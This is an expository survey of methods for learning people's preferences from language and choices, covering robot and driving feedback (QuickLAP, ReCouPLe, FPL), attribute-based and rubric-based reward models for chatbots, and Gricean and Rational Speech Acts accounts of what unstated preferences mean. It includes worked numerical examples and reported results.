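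The gain over descriptions alone was small but grew as the game went on. People kept mentioning the same few strong preferences, so their words soon stopped adding much, while each new choice of flight gave some evidence about all eight features. In one round, the person described preferences about price and stops, and the chosen flight also revealed a preference about arrival time that they hadn't mentioned. A choice can therefore reveal a preference that the words leave out, but only if the relevant feature is already on the list.

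The model can't determine which purpose a message serves. Someone who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general or may just be identifying a flight. Picking whichever of the two simpler models worked better in each round would have raised accuracy to 62.9%, but a real learner can't determine which one that is.

### A nudge and a sentence at the same time

In Lin and colleagues' game, the learner had to infer the chosen flight from the words. When a driver turns the wheel while saying "Stay away from the cones!", the learner sees the action directly. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the words and the action to update a self-driving car's feature weights during the drive.

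Without a comment from the driver, the car would compare its planned path with the corrected one and add the change in each feature, ΔΦ, to that feature's weight. This goes wrong when features change together. Steering away from a cone also moves the car away from the middle of its lane, so the car would learn that the driver dislikes the middle of the lane.

QuickLAP sends GPT-4o the driver's words, the list of features and the amount by which the nudge changed each one. A first request returns a relevance mask, *r*. A second returns two numbers for each feature: a suggested change to its weight, μ (mu), and a confidence, *m*, between 0 and 1. The weight of feature *i* then changes as follows:

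new wᵢ = old wᵢ + (σᵢ² × ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢ × σᵢ² + 1)

The number σ² (sigma squared) measures how little the words are trusted. It is close to zero when confidence is near 1 and very large when confidence is near 0. The number Λ (capital lambda) measures how strongly a feature's weight resists change. In the experiments, it was about 1 for features that the mask kept and about a million for the rest.

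Suppose the nudge raised the safe-distance-from-cones feature by 0.3, and GPT-4o suggests raising its weight by 1.5. Taking σ² as ((1 − m)/m)², a simple version of the formula in the paper, gives these results:

| Confidence in the words | σ² | Change in the cone weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 0.37 |
| close to 0 | very large | 0.30 |

The words determine the change when confidence is high, and the nudge determines it when confidence is low. If the same nudge lowered lane alignment by 0.4 but the mask marks that feature as irrelevant, the huge Λ keeps the feature's weight almost unchanged.

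Abi Nader and colleagues simulated a driver who corrected the car four times near traffic cones. They measured error as the mean squared difference between the learned and true weights, after rescaling both to a common size. One comparison method used only the nudge, and another used the nudge and the mask but not the suggested change.

| Scene | Nudge only | Nudge and mask | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
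| Two lanes, cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

According to its abstract, QuickLAP reduces error by over 70%. Compared with using the nudge alone, the reduction is that large in the first two scenes, but it is 23% and 35% in the more crowded ones.

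Even a vague remark helped. The average error fell from 0.51 without words to 0.28 with "Be careful" and 0.17 with the more specific "Steer clear of the cone". GPT-4o could interpret "Be careful" because the researchers had told it that the nudge moved the car away from a cone. Errors were significantly higher when they withheld that information.

A version of QuickLAP that used GPT-4o's suggested changes but left the nudge out of the formula did about as well as the full method in simulation, but worse with real people. Fifteen non-experts watched a target behaviour, then tried to teach it to a simulated car by using a steering wheel and speaking. QuickLAP's error was significantly lower than that of the words-only version (p = 0.015) and the nudge-only version (p = 0.040). Participants ranked it above both, but didn't find it significantly easier to use than nudging alone.

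The difference probably arose because the simulated remarks all concerned the cone, while real drivers said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. One participant said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle, and the remark kept the car from learning the wrong preference from the steering. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", and GPT-4o inferred the meaning from the scene. These are single incidents, and Abi Nader and colleagues did not test contradictory feedback systematically.

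### How much is "a bit"?

After identifying the right feature, a system must still decide how much to change its weight. Sentiment software scores how positive or negative the words are, so a polite owner and a blunt one could end up with different weights for the same preference. GPT-4o has to turn "a bit further from the cones" into a number on QuickLAP's scale of 0 to 6, but the phrase doesn't specify which number.

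QuickLAP limits the damage by capping GPT-4o's suggested change to a feature's weight at five times the amount by which the nudge changed the feature. A gentle nudge therefore allows only a small change in the weight. But if a driver turns the wheel and adds "and slow down" without braking, the speed feature may hardly change, and the cap then removes most of the change in speed weight the driver asked for.

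People can more easily say which way a robot's behavior should change than by how much. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) presents a method that learns from remarks such as "go slower" or "move farther from the stove". The researchers train neural networks to represent robot runs and remarks as vectors in the same space, so the robot can relate a remark to differences between runs. The robot uses this space to improve its next run and to learn the person's reward. In studies with people, participants rated the method 23.9% higher on average than learning from choices between runs, and it was 11.3% more time-efficient.

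A choice between two robot runs conveys at most one bit of information. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also gives people no way to explain why they made it. The paper follows up earlier work by adding active learning, in which the robot selects what to ask about. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024) also combine active learning with language, using a language model to interpret remarks alongside rankings of runs.

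"Go slower" means that a slower run would have been better than the last one, not that the slowest run is best. If the feature is simply speed, a negative weight makes every reduction an improvement, and only other features stop the robot from crawling. A preferred speed needs a feature that measures the distance from that speed. QuickLAP's speed feature works this way, with its highest value at a target speed set in advance. However, a driver who wants to stay below the target can't get that by changing the weight, because lowering it makes the target matter less without changing it.

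### Remarks about something the robot doesn't measure

Suppose the owner says "Mind my phone!" but the robot has no feature for phones. If Sumers and colleagues' software classifies the remark as descriptive, it finds no matching feature, so **f** is all zeros and the weights stay the same.

"Bad robot!" is worse because the software treats it as criticism of everything the robot just did and attributes it to the features it has. If the complaint was about a phone, but the only features are route length and closeness to a bowl, the robot changes its behaviour around bowls. More remarks of this kind make the software more certain of the wrong weights.

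In QuickLAP, whether the car learns from the nudge depends on the mask. If GPT-4o marks the features that the nudge changed as relevant, the car learns from the nudge even when GPT-4o has low confidence. If GPT-4o decides that no feature fits the remark, every Λ is about a million and the car ignores the nudge as well. An empty mask would be a good reason to ask for a new feature, as FLEX's ADD step does. QuickLAP has no such step, though Abi Nader and colleagues suggest generating features with a language model as future work.

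### Preferences with reasons

A preference model that learns its own features from video or robot states can represent things that nobody listed, but it is prone to learning spurious correlations. Giving a short reason for a preference can help with that. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Minjune Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every training comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a model that uses only colour predicts every choice correctly. The reason "I prefer this trajectory because it picks up the large box" shows that size was the difference that mattered.

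Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a neural network to turn each run into a list of numbers, φ. A language model that stays fixed during training turns the task description into another list, θ (theta), and the reason into a third, ψ (psi). The reward is φ·θ, so the description supplies the weights and training adjusts the features. ReCouPLe splits φ into the part that points in the same direction as the reason and the rest:

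φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) × ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Suppose φ has only two numbers, one for size and one for redness. The large red box is (1, 1), the small blue box is (0, 0), and θ is (0.6, 0.8). The large red box gets a reward of 1.4 and the small blue box gets 0, which matches the person's choice. But if the colours are swapped, the small red box gets 0.8 and the large blue box gets 0.6, so the robot picks the wrong box.

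If the reason is size, ψ is (1, 0), and the original difference of 1.4 splits into 0.6 for size and 0.8 for colour. ReCouPLe trains the size part to predict the choice by itself. Its strict version also penalises the square of the remaining difference, here 0.8² = 0.64. The network can remove this penalty by giving red and blue boxes the same second number. The larger box then scores higher whatever its colour. A looser version only encourages the difference due to the reason to be larger than the rest. Real lists have many more numbers, and none of them corresponds exactly to size or colour.

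Hwang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes, then swapped the cubes' colours. When the models learned from images of two tasks, a standard preference model got only 16.7% of the colour-swapped comparisons right for picking up a cube, because it had learned to go by colour. The strict version of ReCouPLe got 70.7% right. With four training tasks, the standard model got 53.3% right and the strict version of ReCouPLe got 96.0%.

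People may not have to explain every choice. In a version of the picking task without images, ReCouPLe scored 82.0% with a reason for every comparison and 78.3% with a reason for only a quarter of them. A standard model trained on that task alone scored 54.0%.

All the choices and reasons came from software, and all the tests were in simulation. In the cube tasks, the reason was always that the cube was larger, and the task description already included "the larger cube". These results show that a reason can stop a model from relying on colour, but not that it can reveal a concern missing from the instruction.

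A person's reason may also be incomplete. Suppose the owner prefers path B because it stays away from both a laptop and a child, but mentions only the laptop. The strict version penalises any reward difference that the laptop doesn't explain, so it trains the robot to ignore the child. The looser version leaves some room for the second concern. It also did better in tests with four or five possible reasons per task and misleading background colours. It scored 79.3% and 90.0% on two tasks, compared with 71.3% and 76.0% for the strict version. In those tests, the software tended to name whichever factor contributed most to the preference, whereas people may name the one that is easiest to explain.

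### Letting people name what they compare

People can struggle to choose the better of two runs overall, let alone explain their choice. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves toast from a tray to a plate. In one run it uses its gripper fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. The paper's method, Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), has people name the dimensions they care about, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better run on each.

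A single neural network learns a reward for each dimension from these choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the dimension's name as an extra input. Because the network receives the name as text, it can learn that "speed" and "fast" mean much the same thing. FPL then trains a policy to reproduce recorded runs given their scores on a chosen set of dimensions. The robot's user asks for the scores they want, and can change them without retraining the policy. FPL needs no weights between the rewards because it doesn't combine them into one.

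On four real tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table, FPL outperformed the next best method by 38 percentage points on average, with 20 attempts per method. Robots trained only on success or failure learned to put the plates in the right places but often dropped them.

Part of FPL's advantage could come from collecting more answers per pair of runs. To test this, Torne and colleagues also ran simulations that gave the overall-choice method as many comparisons as FPL. In sorting objects into containers, FPL succeeded 84% of the time and the overall-choice method 79%, a difference within the margin of error. In placing a nut on a peg, FPL was clearly better. The recorded runs were fast for the left peg and slow for the right one, and FPL learned to place the nut on the right peg faster than any recorded run had.

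For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of runs using 41 labels, with about five judgments per pair. Each judgment took roughly half as long as an overall choice, so judging a pair on five dimensions would take more than twice as long as choosing a winner. The labels also changed as the robot improved. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, the person judging it first checked whether it had made each fold at all, and later judged wrinkles and alignment. People can't easily list such concerns at the start, because they notice wrinkles only once the robot can fold.

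Someone still has to choose which dimensions the policy uses and what scores to ask for, and the scores have to stay close to those in the recorded runs. FPL can also lose information that an overall choice would contain. An owner who picks the better of two coffee runs takes the laptop into account without mentioning it. If the owner compares the runs only on "speed" and "spills", a run that carries coffee over the laptop without spilling is not penalized for doing so.

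## Preference models built on attributes that a language model proposes

Preference models for text face the same problem as the coffee robot. A developer may have thousands of comparisons in which people chose between two chatbot answers, but these don't show which features of the answers mattered. Most preference models learn their own features and can pick up spurious correlations, such as a preference for long answers. A developer can instead give the model a list of named attributes, such as "is factually correct" or "is easy to read". Scoring an answer for factual correctness takes a language model, unlike counting its words, which a simple program can do.

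### Scoring answers one attribute at a time

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, wrote a list of 13 attributes, including helpfulness, factuality, readability, level of detail and bias. For each attribute, they ask a language model to rate an answer from 1 to 10 and to output nothing but the number. The answer's length serves as a fourteenth feature. They rescale each feature so that its average in the training data is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, then use logistic regression to find the weights that best predict people's choices:

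P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ·(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rescaled scores of the two answers, and λ is the list of feature weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the linear reward λ·r, so the preference data have to determine only the 14 weights.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do after spilling coffee on a laptop. Answer A explains in technical language how to disconnect the power and dry the keyboard. Answer B is one cheerful sentence about a bag of rice. The scores and weights in this table are invented for illustration:

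| Attribute | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.90 |
| Detail | 0.4 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| Readability | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.60 |

The last column adds up to 1.30, which gives a 79% chance that a person prefers A. The table also shows that A scores higher because its accuracy and detail outweigh its difficult language. A standard preference model would output only one reward for each answer.

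The list can still omit something important. An accurate, detailed and readable guide to making a weapon would score well on all three attributes, and none of Go and colleagues' 13 attributes covers danger either. This omission was reasonable because their data came from judgments of helpfulness, but a developer who reused the list for a public chatbot would have no feature that measures danger.

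### Accuracy and over-optimisation

Go and colleagues used 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. HH-RLHF contains people's choices between chatbot answers, and SHP contains Reddit replies ranked by votes. They tried GPT-3.5 and the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL as scorers, and compared the results with a standard preference model that they made by fine-tuning Flan-T5-XL.

They didn't report how often their model predicted people's choices correctly. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) later measured this in *Dataset Featurization*, using GPT-4 as the scorer. The 14 features predicted 68.9% of choices correctly on HH-RLHF and 65.9% on SHP, where random guessing would get 50%.

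Go and colleagues were more interested in over-optimisation. A developer who generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward will tend to keep answers that the preference model overrates. The more answers there are to choose from, the worse this gets. To measure the effect, the researchers needed a known "true" preference, so they used an existing preference model, the gold model, in place of a person. It labelled the training comparisons, and the new models learned from its labels. Each new model then picked its favourite out of *n* answers, and the researchers checked whether the gold model's score rose along with the new model's as *n* increased. These are the rank correlations between the two scores, where 1 means that they always rose together:

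| Model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Attributes scored by Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Standard preference model | 0.665 | 0.057 |

GPT-3.5 had an easier test because cost limited it to 16 answers per question, while the other two models chose from up to 256. The fair comparison is between the two models based on Flan-T5-XL. Of these, the attribute model was far more resistant. On SHP, choosing more strictly by the standard model's score had almost no reliable effect on the gold model's score.

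To test quality, each model picked the best of 16 answers, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared that pick with a random one of the 16. On HH-RLHF, Claude 2 preferred the Flan-T5-XL attribute model's pick 74.2% of the time and the standard model's pick 58.8% of the time. On SHP, the figures were 58.0% and 56.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the attribute model reached 81.0% on HH-RLHF and 67.2% on SHP, but in a single run.

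Splitting the judgment into attributes explains little of this advantage. When Go and colleagues kept only the question about helpfulness, the score on HH-RLHF was still 70.7%. Six attributes gave 75.4% and all 14 gave 74.2%, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points. Most of the gain over the standard model therefore came from using a language model to judge the responses. The researchers suggest that 20,000 comparisons may have been too few for the standard model, while a prompted language model can draw on what it learned in training. Consistent with this, an existing preference model trained on much more data scored 82.9%.

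The short list of attributes makes the model stable. Go and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate halves of the data and found that the attribute models agreed closely with each other once they had about 500 comparisons. Standard models continued to disagree, especially with little data.

### Finding attributes in the texts

Go and colleagues wrote their list of attributes by hand and suggested using a language model to find them in future work. Bravansky and colleagues did this with 1,000 preferred answers from each dataset. GPT-4o compared each answer with five others and proposed five features that set it apart, such as a playful tone. The researchers sorted the roughly 5,000 candidates into 1,000 clusters of similar descriptions. They kept one description from each cluster and dropped any that applied to fewer than 5% of the answers.

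To choose among the rest, the method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Putting "employs a playful and whimsical tone" before an answer that contains jokes makes the jokes easier to predict, so the perplexity falls. At each step, the method adds the feature that lowers the average perplexity most. It stops at 50 features, or earlier if no remaining feature lowers the perplexity. GPT-4 then rates answers on the selected features, and a linear model learns the weights as before.

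| Features | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and colleagues' 14 | 68.9% | 65.9% | 81% | 56.2% |
| First 5 found | 63.6% | 61.9% | 83% | 65.1% |
| First 14 found | 65.5% | 65.8% | 82% | 68.5% |
| All 50 found | 68.1% | 67.9% | 80% | 55% |

(The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's pick to a random answer.)

With 50 features, the automatic method was 0.8 points less accurate than the handmade list on HH-RLHF and 2 points more accurate on SHP. On HH-RLHF, the largest weights were on "includes educational content" (0.283), "implies a misunderstanding" (−0.215) and "is structured with clear, distinct sections" (0.206). On SHP, the largest weight was on "conveys surprise or unexpectedness" (0.217). Surprise is a plausible reason to upvote a Reddit comment, though few people would list it as a quality of a good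 answer.

On SHP, going from 14 to 50 features raised prediction accuracy by about 2 points but lowered the win rate of the model's picks by more than 13. This may be because the 50-feature model was better at imitating Reddit voters, whose taste GPT-4 Turbo does not share.

The method selects features without looking at people's choices, which Bravansky and colleagues intended as a way to keep biases in those choices out of the features. But a feature that helps to predict a text may have nothing to do with why anyone liked it. For example, "offers a broader perspective on job treatment" has a weight of 0.111 on SHP, but it looks like an accident of the sample. The method can also miss a feature that does affect people's choices, which is harder to spot. People reject insulting answers, so insults will be rare among 1,000 preferred ones, and the 5% rule could remove that feature before the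 linear model is fitted.

### Finding attributes in people's choices

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) infers principles from people's choices between answers. This reverses constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles (a constitution) and a language model judges answers by it. A language model reads two answers and the person's choice, and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". After merging similar rules, the method uses a language model to apply each one to every comparison and decide whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or isn't relevant. It ranks the rules by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the best few. A language model then reads this unweighted list and picks an answer.

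Testing such a list is difficult because language models already share many common preferences. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of human comparisons, GPT-4o did about as well without the principles as with them. The researchers therefore reversed every choice in the dataset, so that GPT-4o's own preferences would lead to wrong answers. Using principles derived from 324 reversed comparisons, GPT-4o matched 61% of 324 new ones, compared with 34% without principles. In a smaller version of this test, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance even with the principles GPT-4o had written, which suggests that a readable list is of little use if the model applying it falls back on its own preferences.

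In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) learn features from pairs of answers instead of asking a language model to guess why one answer was preferred. They convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder re-expresses the difference using 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair. GPT-5 then looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of that feature. Logistic regression estimates how much each feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred.

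Movva and colleagues' method found preferences that a developer would be unlikely to list. On LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, refusing the user's request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 choices in which this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would get 25%, with no clear loss on other tests. None of the top ten principles that Findeis and colleagues' method produced for LMArena mentioned this preference. In Movva and colleagues' own comparison of the two methods across five datasets, 43 of their top 50 features predicted choices significantly, compared with 28 of 50 principles from Findeis and colleagues' method.

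Learning attributes from choices can find ones that whoever wrote a list would have overlooked, but it can miss others. Movva and colleagues point out that it can't detect a preference about an attribute when paired answers never differ on it. If no answer leaks private information, for example, the method won't find a feature for privacy. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Their method would therefore probably miss factuality, which had the third-largest weight in Go and colleagues' model of HH-RLHF.

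### A checklist for each question

All of these methods apply one list of attributes to a whole dataset, whereas a rubric lists criteria for a single question. Rubrics have become a popular source of rewards because, as *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) explains, they extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The writing model also saw a reference answer. Another language model, the judge, checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is:

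r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each *c* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w* is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

A rubric for the spilled coffee might have one criterion of each kind: advising the user to disconnect the power (1.0), advising them to wait before switching the laptop on again (0.7), mentioning a repair shop (0.3) and not suggesting a microwave (0.9). An answer that meets all but the microwave criterion earns 2.0/2.9 = 0.69, while one that only advises disconnecting the power earns 1.9/2.9 = 0.66, because it also avoids the pitfall. The weighted sum therefore ranks the dangerous answer slightly higher. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which uses rubrics for questions about images, deals with this by cancelling the credit from the other criteria when an answer falls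 into a pitfall.

Gunjal and colleagues compared ways of writing rubrics on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking schemes written by physicians. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Basis of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
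| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics were about as good as the human-written ones, but only when the model could see a reference answer. Without one, the score fell by 3.9 points. Similarly, in ALGAE, GPT-4o proposed better features after seeing a demonstration than from a task description alone. The reference answer probably shows the model requirements that are missing from the question.

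Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method did significantly better than comparison with a reference answer, but their table shows a difference of only 0.3 points. HealthBench also marks answers with rubrics, which may favour models trained with rubrics. But rubric training improved results on multiple-choice science questions too, so the benefit isn't limited to tests marked with rubrics.

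A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics for individual questions. Gunjal and colleagues say this is because a generic list misses the requirements and common mistakes specific to each question. Go and colleagues' 13 attributes have the same limitation. An attribute like "enough detail" can't specify that an answer about chest pain must mention calling an ambulance.

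The best results, including those in the table, came from a version without the formula, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. This removed the need to set exact weights, but it also made it impossible to see how much each criterion counted.

Training with rubrics doesn't improve every quality equally. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on about 320 prompts with criteria written by experts. The average share of criteria met rose from 0.756 to 0.795 on 81 other prompts, which the researchers also used to choose the best version of the model. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but still failed to meet some about content and facts. The training score peaked after three passes through the data and then fell.

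Rubrics can also come from people's choices, as Findeis and colleagues' principles do. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists several recent methods that derive rubrics from pairwise comparisons.

### Do the scores match the names?

An attribute's name is a reliable guide to the preference model only if the scores measure what the name describes. Some of the GPT-3.5 scores that Go and colleagues print are clearly wrong. GPT-3.5 rated one answer above average for factuality, at 0.278 on the rescaled measure, although it said that a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" painted the Mona Lisa in the late 18th century. Another answer, which named Gian Lorenzo Bernini as the painter, got −0.851. Both names are wrong, but the first answer was longer and more elaborate, and GPT-3.5 gave it the same high score for detail as a correct answer.

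Changing the language model that scores the answers can also change what people appear to prefer. In HH-RLHF, the weight on readability was 0.184 with GPT-3.5's scores but −0.120 with Flan-T5-XL's, so the same human choices appeared to show a liking for readable answers under the first model and a dislike of them under the second.

When Go and colleagues reworded all the attribute descriptions, the model's win rate went from 74.2% to 71.7%, a difference within the margin of error. The model as a whole therefore tolerates changes in wording, but individual scores may still be wrong, since an error in one attribute may cancel an error in another. Better scorers are a more convincing remedy. The model's picks improved steadily with larger versions of Flan-T5, and current language models would probably handle the invented painter correctly.

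Movva and colleagues check their descriptions by giving another language model only the description and having it mark which of two answers shows the attribute more. They then correlate its marks with the feature's values. The average correlation was 0.33. About 20 of the 32 features per dataset passed a significance test, and the researchers discard the rest. They warn that a short phrase rarely captures everything that activates a feature and recommend reading examples as well.

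### Overlap and length

If "helpful" and "detailed" always receive the same score, weights of 0.4 and 0 make the same predictions as weights of 0.2 and 0.2. Someone who saw only the first pair would conclude that detail doesn't matter. Most of Go and colleagues' attributes rise and fall together, which may be why helpfulness had the largest weight with GPT-3.5 (0.246) and almost none with Flan-T5-XL (0.037). Among Bravansky and colleagues' top ten features for SHP, "provides minimal detail and context" (−0.172) and "is longer and more detailed" (0.170) are near opposites, so including both comes close to counting one feature twice.

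Merging duplicates does not always improve results. When Findeis and colleagues removed the merging step from their method, results got worse in two of four scenarios and better in the other two. They suggest that repeating a principle may help when it goes against the language model's own preferences. Clustering merges descriptions with similar meanings, but attributes with different meanings can still occur in the same answers. For example, "includes educational content" and "provides detailed explanations and examples" both have large weights on HH-RLHF, and answers with one will often have the other. Movva and colleagues reduce this overlap by keeping the number of features small. On average, 18 of their 32 features were both distinct from the others and well described.

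Length causes similar confusion because a longer answer is more likely to contain almost any given feature. Suppose 100 comparisons each involve one answer with examples and one without. In 80 of them, the answer with examples is longer, and it wins 60 times. In the other 20, it is shorter, and it wins 5 times. The longer answer wins 75% of the time in both groups, so length fully explains the 65% overall win rate that makes people seem to like examples.

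Findeis and colleagues found that the rule "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97.1% of the choices on LMArena and agreed with 57.1% of those, though few people would give that as their reason. To separate the effects of other features from length, Movva and colleagues include the difference in word count in their regression. With this control, formatting with headings, lists and bold text still raised an answer's chance of winning on LMArena by 19 percentage points. The control can overcorrect, however, because a thorough explanation needs more words than a superficial one, so holding length constant also removes some of the effect of thoroughness.

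### Associations and reasons

An attribute may predict which answers people choose without being their reason for choosing them, even if it is scored accurately and doesn't overlap with other attributes. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. People apparently disliked these answers because they brought up an irrelevant subject. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the questions weren't about sustainability. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the people who made the choices described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

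The distinction matters once a chatbot learns from these choices. Someone who asks how to make their house more energy-efficient wants to hear about sustainability, and a reward model that always penalizes the subject would give the best answer a lower score. Testing the model on held-out comparisons from the same dataset wouldn't reveal the mistake, because sustainability is irrelevant in those comparisons too. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their principles don't show what caused the choices and that several lists of principles may explain the same data equally well.

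Movva and colleagues also compared their features with explanations written by some of the annotators. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the roughly four features active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The features are therefore related to the reasons people give for their choices, but about 40% of the explanations matched none of the active features. People's explanations of their own choices also aren't fully reliable.

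Three outside researchers checked 47 of the features and found all of them clear and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. These ratings show that the descriptions make sense to experts, but not that they are true. For example, the description of the sustainability feature is clear, but someone who read only that description would draw the wrong conclusion.

Predictive performance on held-out data gives a rough idea of how much the named features miss. Movva and colleagues measured this with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Their features scored 0.672 on average, compared with 0.766 for a neural network that could use anything in the text, so they captured about two thirds of the network's improvement over guessing. The remaining third may include preferences that no feature describes, as well as spurious correlations that only the network can use.

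A single set of weights also reflects the average person's preferences. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) criticises reward models built on sparse autoencoders because their weights are typically the same for every input. It also objects that these models learn their features separately from the reward, so the features may not be relevant to preferences. Movva and colleagues found that the annotators of Community Alignment generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting the weight on this feature for each person, using up to 16 of their conversations, improved AUC by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but because the feature has a name, a developer can choose to personalise formatting without personalising political opinions.

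## What people leave unsaid and what their silence means

An owner who says "bring me a coffee" tells the robot nothing about the laptop. The owner may not mind what happens to it, may think the risk too obvious to mention, or may not have thought about it. To decide which is most likely, the robot needs some idea of how people choose what to say.

### Grice's maxim of quantity

In the classic account, *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice treats conversation as a cooperative activity. He lists maxims that speakers normally follow and listeners expect them to follow. Two of them concern quantity: "Make your contribution as informative as is required" and "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required." Grice compares this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. He wrote the maxims for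 exchanges of information but said they should also cover talk that directs other people's actions, as instructions do.

A listener who expects the maxims to hold can infer things the speaker didn't say. In one of Grice's examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues, "and he hasn't been to prison yet". That is true of most bank employees, so the listener looks for a reason to mention it, such as that the friend is easily tempted.

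This helps explain why people leave out the obvious. "Bring me a coffee, and don't pour it on the floor" takes longer to say than "Bring me a coffee", and it suggests that the robot has poured coffee on the floor before. Grice was less sure of the second maxim than of the first, since too much information might only waste time. But he noted that listeners may also look for a point in the extra information when there isn't one.

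The owner's silence means different things under the two maxims. When the robot can't be expected to know whether the laptop matters, the owner should mention it if it does, according to the first maxim, so silence suggests that it doesn't. But if any sensible helper would know that the laptop matters, the owner should leave it out under the second maxim, and silence suggests nothing. People also break the maxims. Grice describes speakers who refuse to say more, and speakers who can't be informative enough without claiming something they lack evidence for. So an owner might not mention a medical reason for wanting the cup on the left, or a lid that might leak.

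### The Rational Speech Acts model

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this kind of reasoning into probabilities. Their approach became known as the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model. A listener hears an utterance *u* and works out which object *m* the speaker means:

P(m | u) = P(u | m) × P(m) / (sum of P(u | m′) × P(m′) over all objects m′)

This is Bayes' rule. P(m) is how likely the speaker was to refer to the object in the first place, and P(u | m) is how likely the speaker would be to choose those words for it. The model assumes that speakers prefer specific words:

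P(u | m) = (1/|u|) / (sum of 1/|u′| over all utterances u′ that fit m)

Here |u| is the number of objects the utterance fits. A word that fits only one object is twice as attractive as one that fits two.

Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, give an example in which the listener learns from what the speaker leaves out. There are three faces, one with glasses and a hat, one with only glasses, and one with neither. The speaker can say "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat", and says "my friend has glasses". Because "glasses" fits two faces and "hat" fits only one, a speaker whose friend wears both would say "hat" two thirds of the time and "glasses" one third of the time. A speaker whose friend wears only glasses would always say "glasses". If the faces were equally likely at the start, the probability that the friend has no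 hat is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75, compared with 0.5 if the listener took the sentence literally.

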